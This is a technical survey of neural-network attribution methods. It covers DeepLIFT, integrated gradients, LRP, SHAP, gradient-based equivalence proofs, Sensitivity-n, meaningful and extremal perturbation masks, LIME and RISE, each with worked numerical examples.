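In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on DNA sequences of 200 letters. Positive examples contained both the GATA and CAGATG patterns, and negative examples contained only one of them. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. The researchers had planted the patterns and so knew what a good classifier needed to find, which makes this firmer evidence than a judgement about which heatmap looks sharper.

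The Rescale rule can give all the credit to one input when the output depends on both. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With a reference of zero for both, the rule credits only the smaller input, although raising either input alone from zero would leave the output at zero. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately and averages over the two orders in which they can occur. For this function, it splits the credit equally. Two heatmaps labelled "DeepLIFT" can therefore come from different rules, as with LRP.

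They can also come from different references. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero image, which matched the background. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or many shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues took another way round the flat region. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the true gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

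$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the one-feature example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. Users can check the result, because the scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs.

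The method produced the "share of the score" values in the first section's table, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same values for the strip. The strip's network has one layer of ReLUs, and the sum entering each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the line from black, so the Rescale ratio is exactly the ReLU's average slope along that line. In deeper networks, the two methods can differ because the average of a product of slopes does not generally equal the product of their averages.

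Sundararajan and colleagues used the scores to find faults in several networks. A question classifier had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, a design flaw caused atoms in the same molecule to receive identical scores even though they had different neighbours. Because the scores have a meaningful total, the researchers could also add them up. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

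### Two axioms and two equivalent networks

Sundararajan and colleagues chose an axiomatic approach because they did not trust experimental tests. If removing the highest-ranked pixels barely lowers the score, the cause may be the explanation, the network or the unnatural image that the removal creates. They therefore proposed two properties that every attribution method should have.

The first axiom, Sensitivity(a), says that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The one-feature example shows that the gradient violates this axiom. The name is confusing because most of the earlier literature uses "sensitivity" to mean the gradient. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) still uses "Sensitivity saliency map" for a map of plain derivatives.

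The second property, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same scores. A ratio of finite differences can break it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with

$$\begin{aligned}
f(x_1, x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \\
g(x_1, x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).
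\end{aligned}$$

These networks give the same output for every input, and both return 1 for (3, 1). They differ only in where they subtract 1. With a zero baseline, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as follows.

| Method | Scores in $f$ | Scores in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, basic rule without the bias in the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
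| LRP, basic rule with the bias in the denominator | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT and LRP both lack implementation invariance. For LRP, this depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. If it does, the basic rule gives the gradient times the input in any ReLU network, and equivalent networks have equal gradients. But that version of LRP fails Sensitivity(a), because it gives $x$ a score of 0 in the one-feature example. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids this problem by using a baseline, but this is not true of the basic rule.

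Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also conflict with the axioms. In $f$, raising $x_2$ lowers the output, so the signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is negative. Both methods block this signal and give $x_2$ a score of zero for every input.

### SHAP and Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a different set of requirements. They consider explanations of the form

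$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. They call methods that fit this form additive feature attribution methods. They list six, including DeepLIFT, LRP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. The other three use Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

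Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties. Local accuracy means that $\phi_0$ and the scores add up to the output. Missingness means that a missing feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. For a given way of simulating missing features, only Shapley values have all three:

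$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|! \, (n - |T| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big].$$

Here $T$ is a set of features that excludes $i$, and $v(T)$ is the output when only the features in $T$ are present. The formula averages the effect of adding feature $i$ over all orders of adding the features, as the first section did for the strip.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) defines $v(T)$ as the expected output when the features in $T$ are known and the others are not. It therefore compares the prediction with an average prediction instead of the prediction for one chosen image. If the brightnesses of the three pixels are independent and all values are equally likely, the average score is 2.33. The strip scores 1.3, which is 1.03 below the average. SHAP divides this difference into 0.15 for A, 0.02 for B and −1.20 for C. C's attribution was positive against a black baseline,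 but it is negative here because C's brightness of 0.1 is well below the average of 0.5.

The number of calculations needed for exact SHAP values roughly doubles with each added feature, so Lundberg and Lee offer approximations. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by regression and works with any model. Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT, using the average input as the reference. Most of the approximations assume that features are independent, which is false for neighbouring pixels.

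### Two proofs of uniqueness

Lundberg and Lee claim that Shapley values are the only scores with their three properties. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar claim for integrated gradients, which is a path method, meaning that it adds up the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input. Citing a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, they argue that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores) and also give zero to any feature the function ignores. Among path methods, only integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, always gives equal scores to two features that have equal values and play interchangeable roles.

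These claims can't both identify the one correct explanation, because the methods disagree on simple functions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the whole straight line from the baseline to $(1, 3)$. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because they depend only on which inputs are present, and the output rises only when both are.

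Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective", and that Shapley values also meet their axioms if a method may average over several paths. Their uniqueness result therefore depends on allowing only one path, which they justify as simpler and requiring less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and a Shapley calculation needs 10,000 runs of the network for each order in which it adds them.

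### Completeness and its other names

The two theories share the requirement that scores add up to a known total. Ancona and colleagues note that it has several names.

| Name | Where it comes from | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Summation to delta | DeepLIFT | Output minus output at the reference |
| Completeness | Integrated gradients | Output minus output at the baseline |
| Efficiency | Cooperative game theory | What the whole group earns |
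| Local accuracy | SHAP | Output minus $\phi_0$ |
| Conservation | LRP | The output itself |

The first four rows state the same equation,

$$\sum_i R_i = S(x) - S(\bar{x}),$$

with different ways of choosing the last term. In game theory that term is usually zero, because a group with no members earns nothing. In SHAP it is the average output. Conservation is slightly different, because LRP has no second input to subtract. It coincides with completeness only if the output at the baseline is zero and no relevance stays with the biases.

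Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), because a feature must account for the whole difference in output if it is the only one that differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider Completeness most useful when people use the output quantity directly, such as an insurance premium. On its own, it is a weak requirement, since a rule that assigned the entire difference to the top left pixel of every photograph would satisfy it.

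### Ancona's two groups and the family inside one of them

Ancona and colleagues sort attribution methods by how they compute their scores. Perturbation-based methods remove, mask or alter features and run the network again. They measure a real change in the output, but they can take hours for a single image. Backpropagation-based methods compute all the scores in one forward and one backward pass, or in several passes whose number doesn't grow with the number of features. Shrikumar and colleagues had used the same two headings earlier in 2017.

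The new part is a gradient-based family within the second group.

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Perturbation-based | Occlusion |
| Backpropagation-based, in the gradient-based family | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale), LRP (epsilon rule) |
| Backpropagation-based, left out of the comparison | Saliency maps, deep Taylor decomposition, Grad-CAM, deconvolution, guided backpropagation |

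The methods in the third row are left out of the family for different reasons. Ancona and colleagues exclude saliency maps, which are computed directly from gradients, because taking absolute values hides negative evidence. Deep Taylor decomposition, a later theory behind some LRP rules, gives only positive scores. The others work only with particular network designs or activation functions. A method outside the family may therefore still use gradients.

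### One chain rule for several methods

In the networks that Ancona and colleagues consider, each unit computes a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$ and passes it through a non-linear function, $x_j = f(z_j)$. The derivative of this unit with respect to a unit directly below it is $w_{ji} f'(z_j)$. Along a longer path, these factors multiply, and the gradient adds up the products over all paths. Ancona and colleagues keep this calculation but allow another function $g$ in place of the slope $f'$:

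$$\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_{ic}} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g(z)_p \Big).$$

Here $P_{ic}$ is the set of paths from feature $i$ to output $c$, and each product is taken over the weights or non-linear functions along one path. Setting $g = f'$ gives the ordinary gradient.

Proposition 1 covers LRP with the epsilon rule. It shows that the relevance of a feature equals its value times this modified derivative, with $g(z) = f(z)/z$. The proof works down from the output. Suppose that the relevance of unit $j$ is its value times its modified derivative, $f(z_j) D_j$. This holds at the output, where $D$ is 1. LRP sends a fraction $w_{ji} x_i / z_j$ of this relevance to unit $i$ in the layer below, which therefore receives

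$$\frac{w_{ji} x_i}{z_j} \, f(z_j) \, D_j = x_i \cdot w_{ji} \, \frac{f(z_j)}{z_j} \, D_j.$$

The right-hand side is the value of unit $i$ times the modified derivative along one more link. Summing over the units above and repeating the step extends the result down to the input. The proof includes the biases in the denominators and assumes ε is negligible.

Proposition 2 makes the same case for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. If $\bar{z}$ is the value entering a non-linear function at the baseline, DeepLIFT multiplies $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ by the modified derivative with

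$$g(z) = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}.$$

This follows almost directly from the chain rule for multipliers. Integrated gradients needs no modified rule, because it averages true gradients.

Comparing $g$ for a few common functions shows when the methods agree. In this table, $\bar{z}$ is 0.

| Function and value | Gradient, $f'(z)$ | LRP, $f(z)/z$ | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
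| Tanh at 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid at 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.25 |

By Proposition 3, LRP with the epsilon rule equals gradient times input if all the non-linear functions are ReLUs. It equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every non-linear function returns 0 for 0, as ReLU and tanh do. All four methods in the family therefore coincide in a ReLU network with no biases, where scaling the input only scales the output and the gradient stays constant along the line from zero to the input.

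The sigmoid is an exception because it returns 0.5 for an input of 0. Dividing its output by an input near 0 gives a very large number, so the relevance ends up on a few features. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, causes the same problem.

The propositions also made LRP easier to implement. Standard neural-network software computes gradients automatically and lets users replace the slope of a non-linear function, so Ancona and colleagues computed LRP scores in a few lines of code. A few months earlier, Shrikumar and colleagues had compared DeepLIFT with gradient times input instead of LRP because they knew of no LRP implementation that ran on graphics processors.

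### Whether LRP is gradient-based

By the end of 2017, the three groups discussed in the previous section had proved that LRP's basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. LRP's inventors had presented it as an alternative to gradients, and in 2015 Samek and colleagues wrote that the algorithm "does not use gradients".

One of these groups included Klaus-Robert Müller, who had co-written the original LRP paper. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved the result for networks with ReLUs and max pooling, treating each bias as an extra input fixed at 1. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the basic rule's heatmaps were very crisp on clean images but became worse with added noise, while saliency maps stayed fairly stable. They explain the crispness partly by the multiplication with the input, which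 gives every zero-valued background pixel a score of zero, so some of LRP's visual advantage over saliency maps came from the image itself.

Ancona and colleagues' proof covers LRP's epsilon rule but not its alpha-beta rule. In a footnote, they add that they do not claim gradient-based methods are better in general, and that LRP counts as gradient-based only for certain non-linear functions. With a sigmoid, for example, $f(z)/z$ isn't the average slope between 0 and $z$, so the formula no longer approximates a gradient.

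Bach and colleagues were also right that LRP works with discontinuous functions. A unit that returns 1 for any positive input and 0 otherwise has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient can't pass through it. LRP uses the ratio of the unit's output to its input, which is 0.5 at an input of 2, so relevance can pass through.

The inventors' claim is therefore right about the procedure, but misleading if it suggests that LRP always gives information that gradients can't. Whether it does depends on which rules and functions the researcher chose, and the name "LRP" covers different choices.

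Papers continued to contrast LRP with gradient-based methods after the proofs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares LRP with "gradient maps" for a network that plays a video game, and finds that only LRP shows changes in the playing strategy. But these maps show the size of the gradient without multiplying it by the input, so the comparison doesn't contradict Ancona's result. *Calibrate to Interpret* repeats that LRP works "without relying on the gradients". *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) separates propagation-based from gradient-based approaches, although it calls them closely related.

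Some later papers also relate the groups differently. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) defines backpropagation-based methods as those that use "rules other than gradients". This definition makes gradient-based methods a separate group, whereas Ancona and colleagues classify them as backpropagation-based. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* comes closer to a compromise. It groups LRP and gradient times input as attribution methods with an implicit baseline, but distinguishes redistributing a prediction from passing back local sensitivities.

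Ancona and colleagues returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (2019). The 2017 abstract had emphasised proofs of equivalence and a new test. The chapter's abstract opens with researchers' continuing disagreement about what an explanation is, and presents gradient information as what the methods have in common. Montavon, one of LRP's inventors, wrote another chapter in the same book, *Gradient-Based Vs. Propagation-Based Explanations* (2019), whose title treats the two as separate categories.

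### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues also call a method "local" if its scores describe the output's response to tiny changes around the input, and "global" if they describe a comparison with a baseline.

Their example is the investment model from the first section, $C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, with $x_1 = 100{,}000$ and $x_2 = 1{,}000$. The local attributions are the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and the global attributions are the shares of the final capital, 105,000 and 10,000. The paper misprints the second share as 1,000, which doesn't match its total of 115,000.

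All the methods in the gradient-based family are global in this sense, because each multiplies some kind of slope by the feature's distance from a baseline. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion has the same form. Its attribution is the feature's value times the average derivative as that feature alone moves from zero to that value. In the strip with A = 1 and B = 0.5, the derivative with respect to A is 1 until A reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. The average is 0.5, which matches the drop in the score when A turns black.

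This definition gives multiplying by the input a clearer purpose than sharpening heatmaps, because it turns a rate into an amount. A method is called global because of what its score is meant to measure, but the amount can still be wrong. Gradient times input is global, yet at $x = 2$ in the one-feature example it gives 0 for a feature whose actual effect is 1, because it uses the slope only at that point.

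### Sensitivity-n

To compare methods by experiment, Ancona and colleagues generalise completeness. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the drop in the output when all of them become zero together:

$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = S(x) - S(x_{[T = 0]}) \quad \text{for every set } T \text{ of } n \text{ features}.$$

Occlusion of single features satisfies sensitivity-$n$ for $n = 1$ by construction. When $n$ is the total number of features, sensitivity-$n$ is completeness with a zero baseline.

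Proposition 4 states that the methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear, in which case they all give the same scores. In the strip, A and B interact, so no pair of scores can match their separate drops of 0.5 and 0 and also add up to the joint drop of 1. The proof assumes that every non-linear model contains such an interaction, which isn't quite true. For $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which has no interaction, occlusion and integrated gradients satisfy the property for every $n$, while gradient times input gives scores twice as large as they should be.

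Since no method can pass completely in a typical network, Ancona and colleagues measure how close each one comes. For each $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features, they choose 100 random sets of $n$ features and calculate the correlation between the summed scores and the actual drops. They average the result over about a thousand examples from each dataset.

For the three-pixel strip, it is possible to test every set.

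| Method | Correlation for single pixels | Correlation for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | −0.72 |

Occlusion does best for single pixels, and integrated gradients does best for pairs, where A and B can disappear together.

Ancona and colleagues tested the methods on image and text classifiers. For handwritten digits, they trained a fully connected and a convolutional network with each of four non-linear functions: ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. They used a small convolutional network for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and a much larger network, Inception V3, for ImageNet photographs. For IMDB film reviews, they trained a shallow network and an LSTM, which reads words in order and uses multiplications to control what it remembers.

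The results were mostly similar to those for the strip. Occlusion was best at finding the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were better for larger sets. An experiment with a handwritten zero shows the same trade-off. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty centre of the digit, which seems a sensible reason for calling it a zero, while occlusion did not. But removing occlusion's highest-ranked pixels changed the score faster at first, and integrated gradients produced the larger change only after about 20 pixels.

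Some other findings depended on the network. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether removing features would raise or lower the score. In the fully connected digit network with tanh, gradient times input came closer to occlusion than the rest of the family. LRP failed with sigmoid and softplus, as the analysis had predicted. On the shallow film-review network, all the methods agreed and had nearly perfect correlations, so each word apparently contributed almost independently.

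DeepLIFT closely matched integrated gradients except on the LSTM, where multiplications caused errors. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ outputs 4 at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. Integrated gradients gives the inputs 2.67 and 1.33, but DeepLIFT as Ancona and colleagues formulate it gives each input 4, for a total of 8 instead of 4. The error is specific to this formulation. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper has a separate rule for products, which gives each input 2 and so produces the correct total.

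The test is weaker than the definition of Sensitivity-n. It measures correlation, which stays the same if every score is doubled, even though the sums would then be wrong. The test also depends on what a value of zero represents in the input. With the scaling Ancona and colleagues chose for their digits, setting a background pixel to zero turns it grey instead of removing it.

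## Perturbation methods and Fong and Vedaldi's account of attribution, 2017–2019

Ancona and colleagues' perturbation-based group contained only occlusion, which covers one patch of the input at a time. Some researchers were already replacing the grey square with a more realistic way of removing a region, and others were combining the responses to thousands of altered inputs. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, at the University of Oxford, used an automated search to find the alteration that lowers the score most, and they also proposed a general definition of an explanation.

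### An explanation as a prediction

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that most heatmap methods are "primarily heuristic". Researchers alter the backward pass and get an attractive picture without stating what a high score means. Fong and Vedaldi instead define an explanation as "a rule that predicts the response of a black box" to certain inputs.

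Their example is a classifier that detects robins. One rule is that the output is positive if and only if the image shows a robin, and another is that rotating an image doesn't change the output. Anyone can test these rules on new images, and the error rate measures how faithful the explanation is. If rotation changes the output for 8 images in 100, the second rule has an error of 0.08. A computer can therefore search for a good rule $Q$ in the same way that it trains a model:

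$$\min_{Q} \; \lambda \, \mathcal{R}(Q) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(Q(x_i; f), x_i, f\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the rule is on image $x_i$, and $\mathcal{R}$ penalises complicated or uninformative rules. For example, "rotations of up to 30 degrees don't matter" is more informative than the same rule for 5 degrees, so the search should look for the largest angle for which the rule holds.

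This definition is much broader than feature importance, since the rotation rule gives no pixel a score. Feature importance comes in with what Fong and Vedaldi call local explanations, which predict the response near one image $x_0$. The gradient supplies such a rule:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0).$$

The three-pixel strip from the first section, with brightnesses A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0.1, has a score of 1.3 and a gradient of (0, 0, 3). The rule predicts that raising C to 0.2 gives a score of 1.6, which is correct. It also predicts that blackening A leaves the score at 1.3, but the score actually falls to 0.8.

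Fong and Vedaldi instead object that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its gradient can't show which parts of a particular image matter. The paper that introduced class saliency maps, which Vedaldi co-wrote, had used a linear model to justify them. He and Fong now argue that what an explanation means depends largely on what the changes to the input mean. The gradient covers every possible small change, but a person looking at a heatmap usually wants to know which regions the network used, so Fong and Vedaldi study what happens when they remove regions.

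### Learning a mask

A mask $m$ gives each pixel $u$ a value from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. Fong and Vedaldi write the altered image as $\Phi(x_0; m)$ and consider three kinds of deletion. Two of them fade the pixel into a replacement $r(u)$, so that its new value is

$$r(u) + m(u)\,\big(x_0(u) - r(u)\big).$$

Deleted pixels are replaced with an average colour that is the same for every pixel, random noise, or a Gaussian blur of the image. The width of the blur grows from zero where the mask is 1 to a maximum $\sigma_0$ of 10 pixels where the mask is 0. The 2017 paper gives the width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur exactly the pixels that the other two kinds of deletion keep.

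In the "deletion game", the computer looks for the smallest deletion that makes the probability of class $c$ collapse:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \; \lambda \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big).$$

The first term adds $\lambda$ for every deleted pixel, and the second is the network's output after the deletion. If deletion turns pixels of the strip black and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the sum is 1.3 with nothing deleted, 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 with A deleted, and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 with A and B deleted, which is the minimum. Occlusion gives B a score of zero because it tests each pixel alone, whereas the mask includes B because the search covers joint deletions. Fong and Vedaldi present this as an advantage over occlusion.

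They also describe a "preservation game", which looks for the smallest part of the image that is sufficient to keep the score high. It can select a different region from the deletion game, which looks for a region whose removal is sufficient to destroy the score. If the mask may cover two pixels of the strip, deleting A and B lowers the score most, but the best pair to keep is A and C, which retains the full score of 1.3.

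### Masks that fool the network

The search can also find a mask that lowers the class score by exploiting a weakness in the network, without identifying the evidence for the class. In a photograph of a cup, one mask added structured swirls along the rim. Another was supposed to delete a pole but drew sharp shapes in the sky. Replacing parts of an image with noise or a constant colour encourages such artefacts because it creates sharp contrasts, so Fong and Vedaldi mostly use blur.

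They also change the objective:

$$\min_{m} \; \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert^{\beta} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ f_c\big(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); m)\big) \big].$$

In the second term, $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask between neighbouring pixels, not a gradient of the network, so the term penalises ragged masks. The third term averages the output over random shifts $\tau$ of up to three pixels, because a mask that relies on exact pixel positions should fail when the image moves. The method also learns a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarges it, which rules out fine patterns. A typical search takes 300 steps.

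### What the masks showed

A mask learned with blur can be tested by removing the region it marks and checking whether the probability of the class falls. Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images, removing the regions with blur, a constant colour or noise. The probabilities fell quickly with all three, so the masks did not depend only on the kind of deletion used to learn them.

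Fong and Vedaldi could also check competing heatmaps by editing the photograph. For an image of a truck, contrastive excitation backprop, another method that sends a class signal backward through the network, highlighted the back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

In a larger experiment, Fong and Vedaldi tested whether faces matter more than feet when a network recognises animals. They used 3,558 images from 76 classes, with the eyes and feet marked, and averaged the mask in a 5-by-5-pixel window around each mark. A lower value means that the search deleted more of that part. The eyes had lower values than the feet in all 76 classes. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. These ratios are rough estimates because they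 come from only 25 tiger images and 22 bison images.

The masks did less well in the pointing game, which tests whether the highest point of a heatmap lies on the object. On the COCO dataset they succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 44.5% for ordinary occlusion, 36.4% for the gradient and 27.9% for always choosing the centre. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected strong results, because the deletion game looks for a minimal region and may find a misleading correlation instead of the object. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar, perhaps because the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars.

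### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, pointed out that the earlier objective adds together a network response, an area and a measure of smoothness. These have no common unit, so the meaning of the trade-off is unclear. In the strip example, the best mask depends on the penalty per pixel. It deletes all three pixels when the penalty is below 0.3, only A and B from 0.3 to 0.5, and nothing above 0.5.

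The 2019 method fixes the area in advance. For a fraction $a$ of the image's $|\Omega|$ pixels, it finds the smooth mask that preserves the highest score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}, \; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} \Phi(m \otimes x).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of masks with a guaranteed minimum smoothness, $\Phi$ is now the network, and $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. The researchers repeat the search with several mask areas and choose the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold, usually the score of the intact image. They call the result an extremal perturbation.

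To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and compare them with a list of zeros followed by as many ones as the target area requires. For a mask of five pixels with a target area of 40%, the list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). If the sorted values are (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1), the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. A very large weight on this penalty makes the final area match the target almost exactly, and the choice of weight then has little effect on the mask.

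An extremal perturbation implies that no smaller mask should reach the same score, which is a stronger prediction than the 2017 mask allows. The prediction holds only for masks in the smooth set, and only if the search has found the best mask at each area. Fong and colleagues also tested whether larger preserved regions give higher scores, up to the chosen area, and found that they do for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. However, keeping about 15% of one porcupine photograph gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

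In the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC dataset, the new masks scored 88.0% with the VGG-16 network, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored higher, 90.4% to 88.9%. An extremal mask is nearly binary and has no single highest point, so the researchers created one by adding the masks for four areas and smoothing the total. The test therefore measures a combination of masks rather than a single extremal perturbation.

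### LIME, prediction difference analysis and RISE

Other perturbation methods don't search for one decisive change. In lecture slides, Lee (2022) separates how a method removes features from how it summarises the network's responses. Prediction difference analysis and meaningful perturbations stand out for how they remove features, and LIME and RISE for how they summarise responses.

Prediction difference analysis, by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues (2017), removes one small patch at a time. Instead of painting the patch grey, it considers many values that would be plausible given the surrounding pixels and averages the class probability over them:

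$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\setminus i}) \, p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, v).$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image without patch $i$, and $v$ is a possible content for the patch. The score compares this average with the original probability.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random combinations of them and records the network's responses. It then fits a linear model in which each superpixel is either present or absent, giving more weight to altered images that stay close to the original. The model's slopes are the superpixels' importance scores. Fong and Vedaldi point out that LIME needed 5,000 samples, while their method needed 300 steps, and that LIME's heatmap can't be finer than its superpixels.

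Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE multiplies the photograph by $N$ random masks. Each pixel's score is a weighted average of the responses, with the pixel's mask values as the weights:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N \bar{m}} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot m^{(n)}\big) \, m^{(n)}_i,$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average mask value. A pixel scores highly if the network tends to respond strongly when the pixel is visible.

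The table shows the results of applying simplified versions of these methods to the strip, using its raw score. For LIME and RISE, all eight combinations of black and visible pixels count equally. For prediction difference analysis, the pixels are assumed to be independent, with all brightnesses equally likely.

| Method | Alteration | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One pixel turns black | Drop in the output | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
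| Prediction difference analysis | One pixel takes its plausible values | Average drop | 0.13 | 0 | −1.20 |
| LIME | Random sets turn black | Slope of a linear fit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| RISE | Random sets turn black | Average output when the pixel is visible | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Occlusion and prediction difference analysis give different results for C because C is brighter than black but darker than a typical pixel. LIME and RISE use the same eight measurements, but their scores differ because LIME reports each pixel's effect and RISE reports an average output. In this simplified setting, each RISE score is 0.775 plus half of the LIME slope, so a pixel that the network ignored would still score 0.775, and the two methods give the same information about how the pixels compare.

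### Saliency, attribution and explanation

In their 2017 paper, Fong and Vedaldi used "explanation" for any predictive rule and "saliency" for the narrower task of finding the regions "used by the black box to produce the output value". When they expanded the paper into a book chapter in 2019, they presented the same method as an answer to the problem of attribution. The extremal-perturbations paper describes this problem as "identifying the parts of an input that are responsible for a model's output". The published abstract by Fong and colleagues refers instead to the parts of an image that are "the most responsible". In both versions, attribution is the task, and a saliency map is the resulting picture when the input is an image. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) treats "attribution heatmaps" and "saliency maps" as synonyms.

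Attribution in this sense needs neither the baseline nor the fixed total that Sundararajan and colleagues require. The values of an extremal mask add up to its area, regardless of the network's output. Fong and colleagues also extend the term by applying masks to the 528 feature maps of a layer in GoogLeNet and calling the result channel attribution.

Their groupings of earlier methods changed as well. The 2017 groups have no formal headings, so the table describes them.

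| Method | 2017 paper | 2019 paper | 2020 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class saliency map | Backpropagation | Backpropagation and approximation | Propagation and approximation |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | Backpropagation | Backpropagation | Propagation |
| LRP, CAM, Grad-CAM | Combines activations with weights or a backward signal | Backpropagation | Propagation |
| Occlusion | Edits the image | Perturbation | Perturbation |
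| LIME | Discussed separately | Approximation | Approximation |
| RISE | Not yet published | Perturbation | Perturbation |
| Integrated gradients | Not included | Not included | Propagation |

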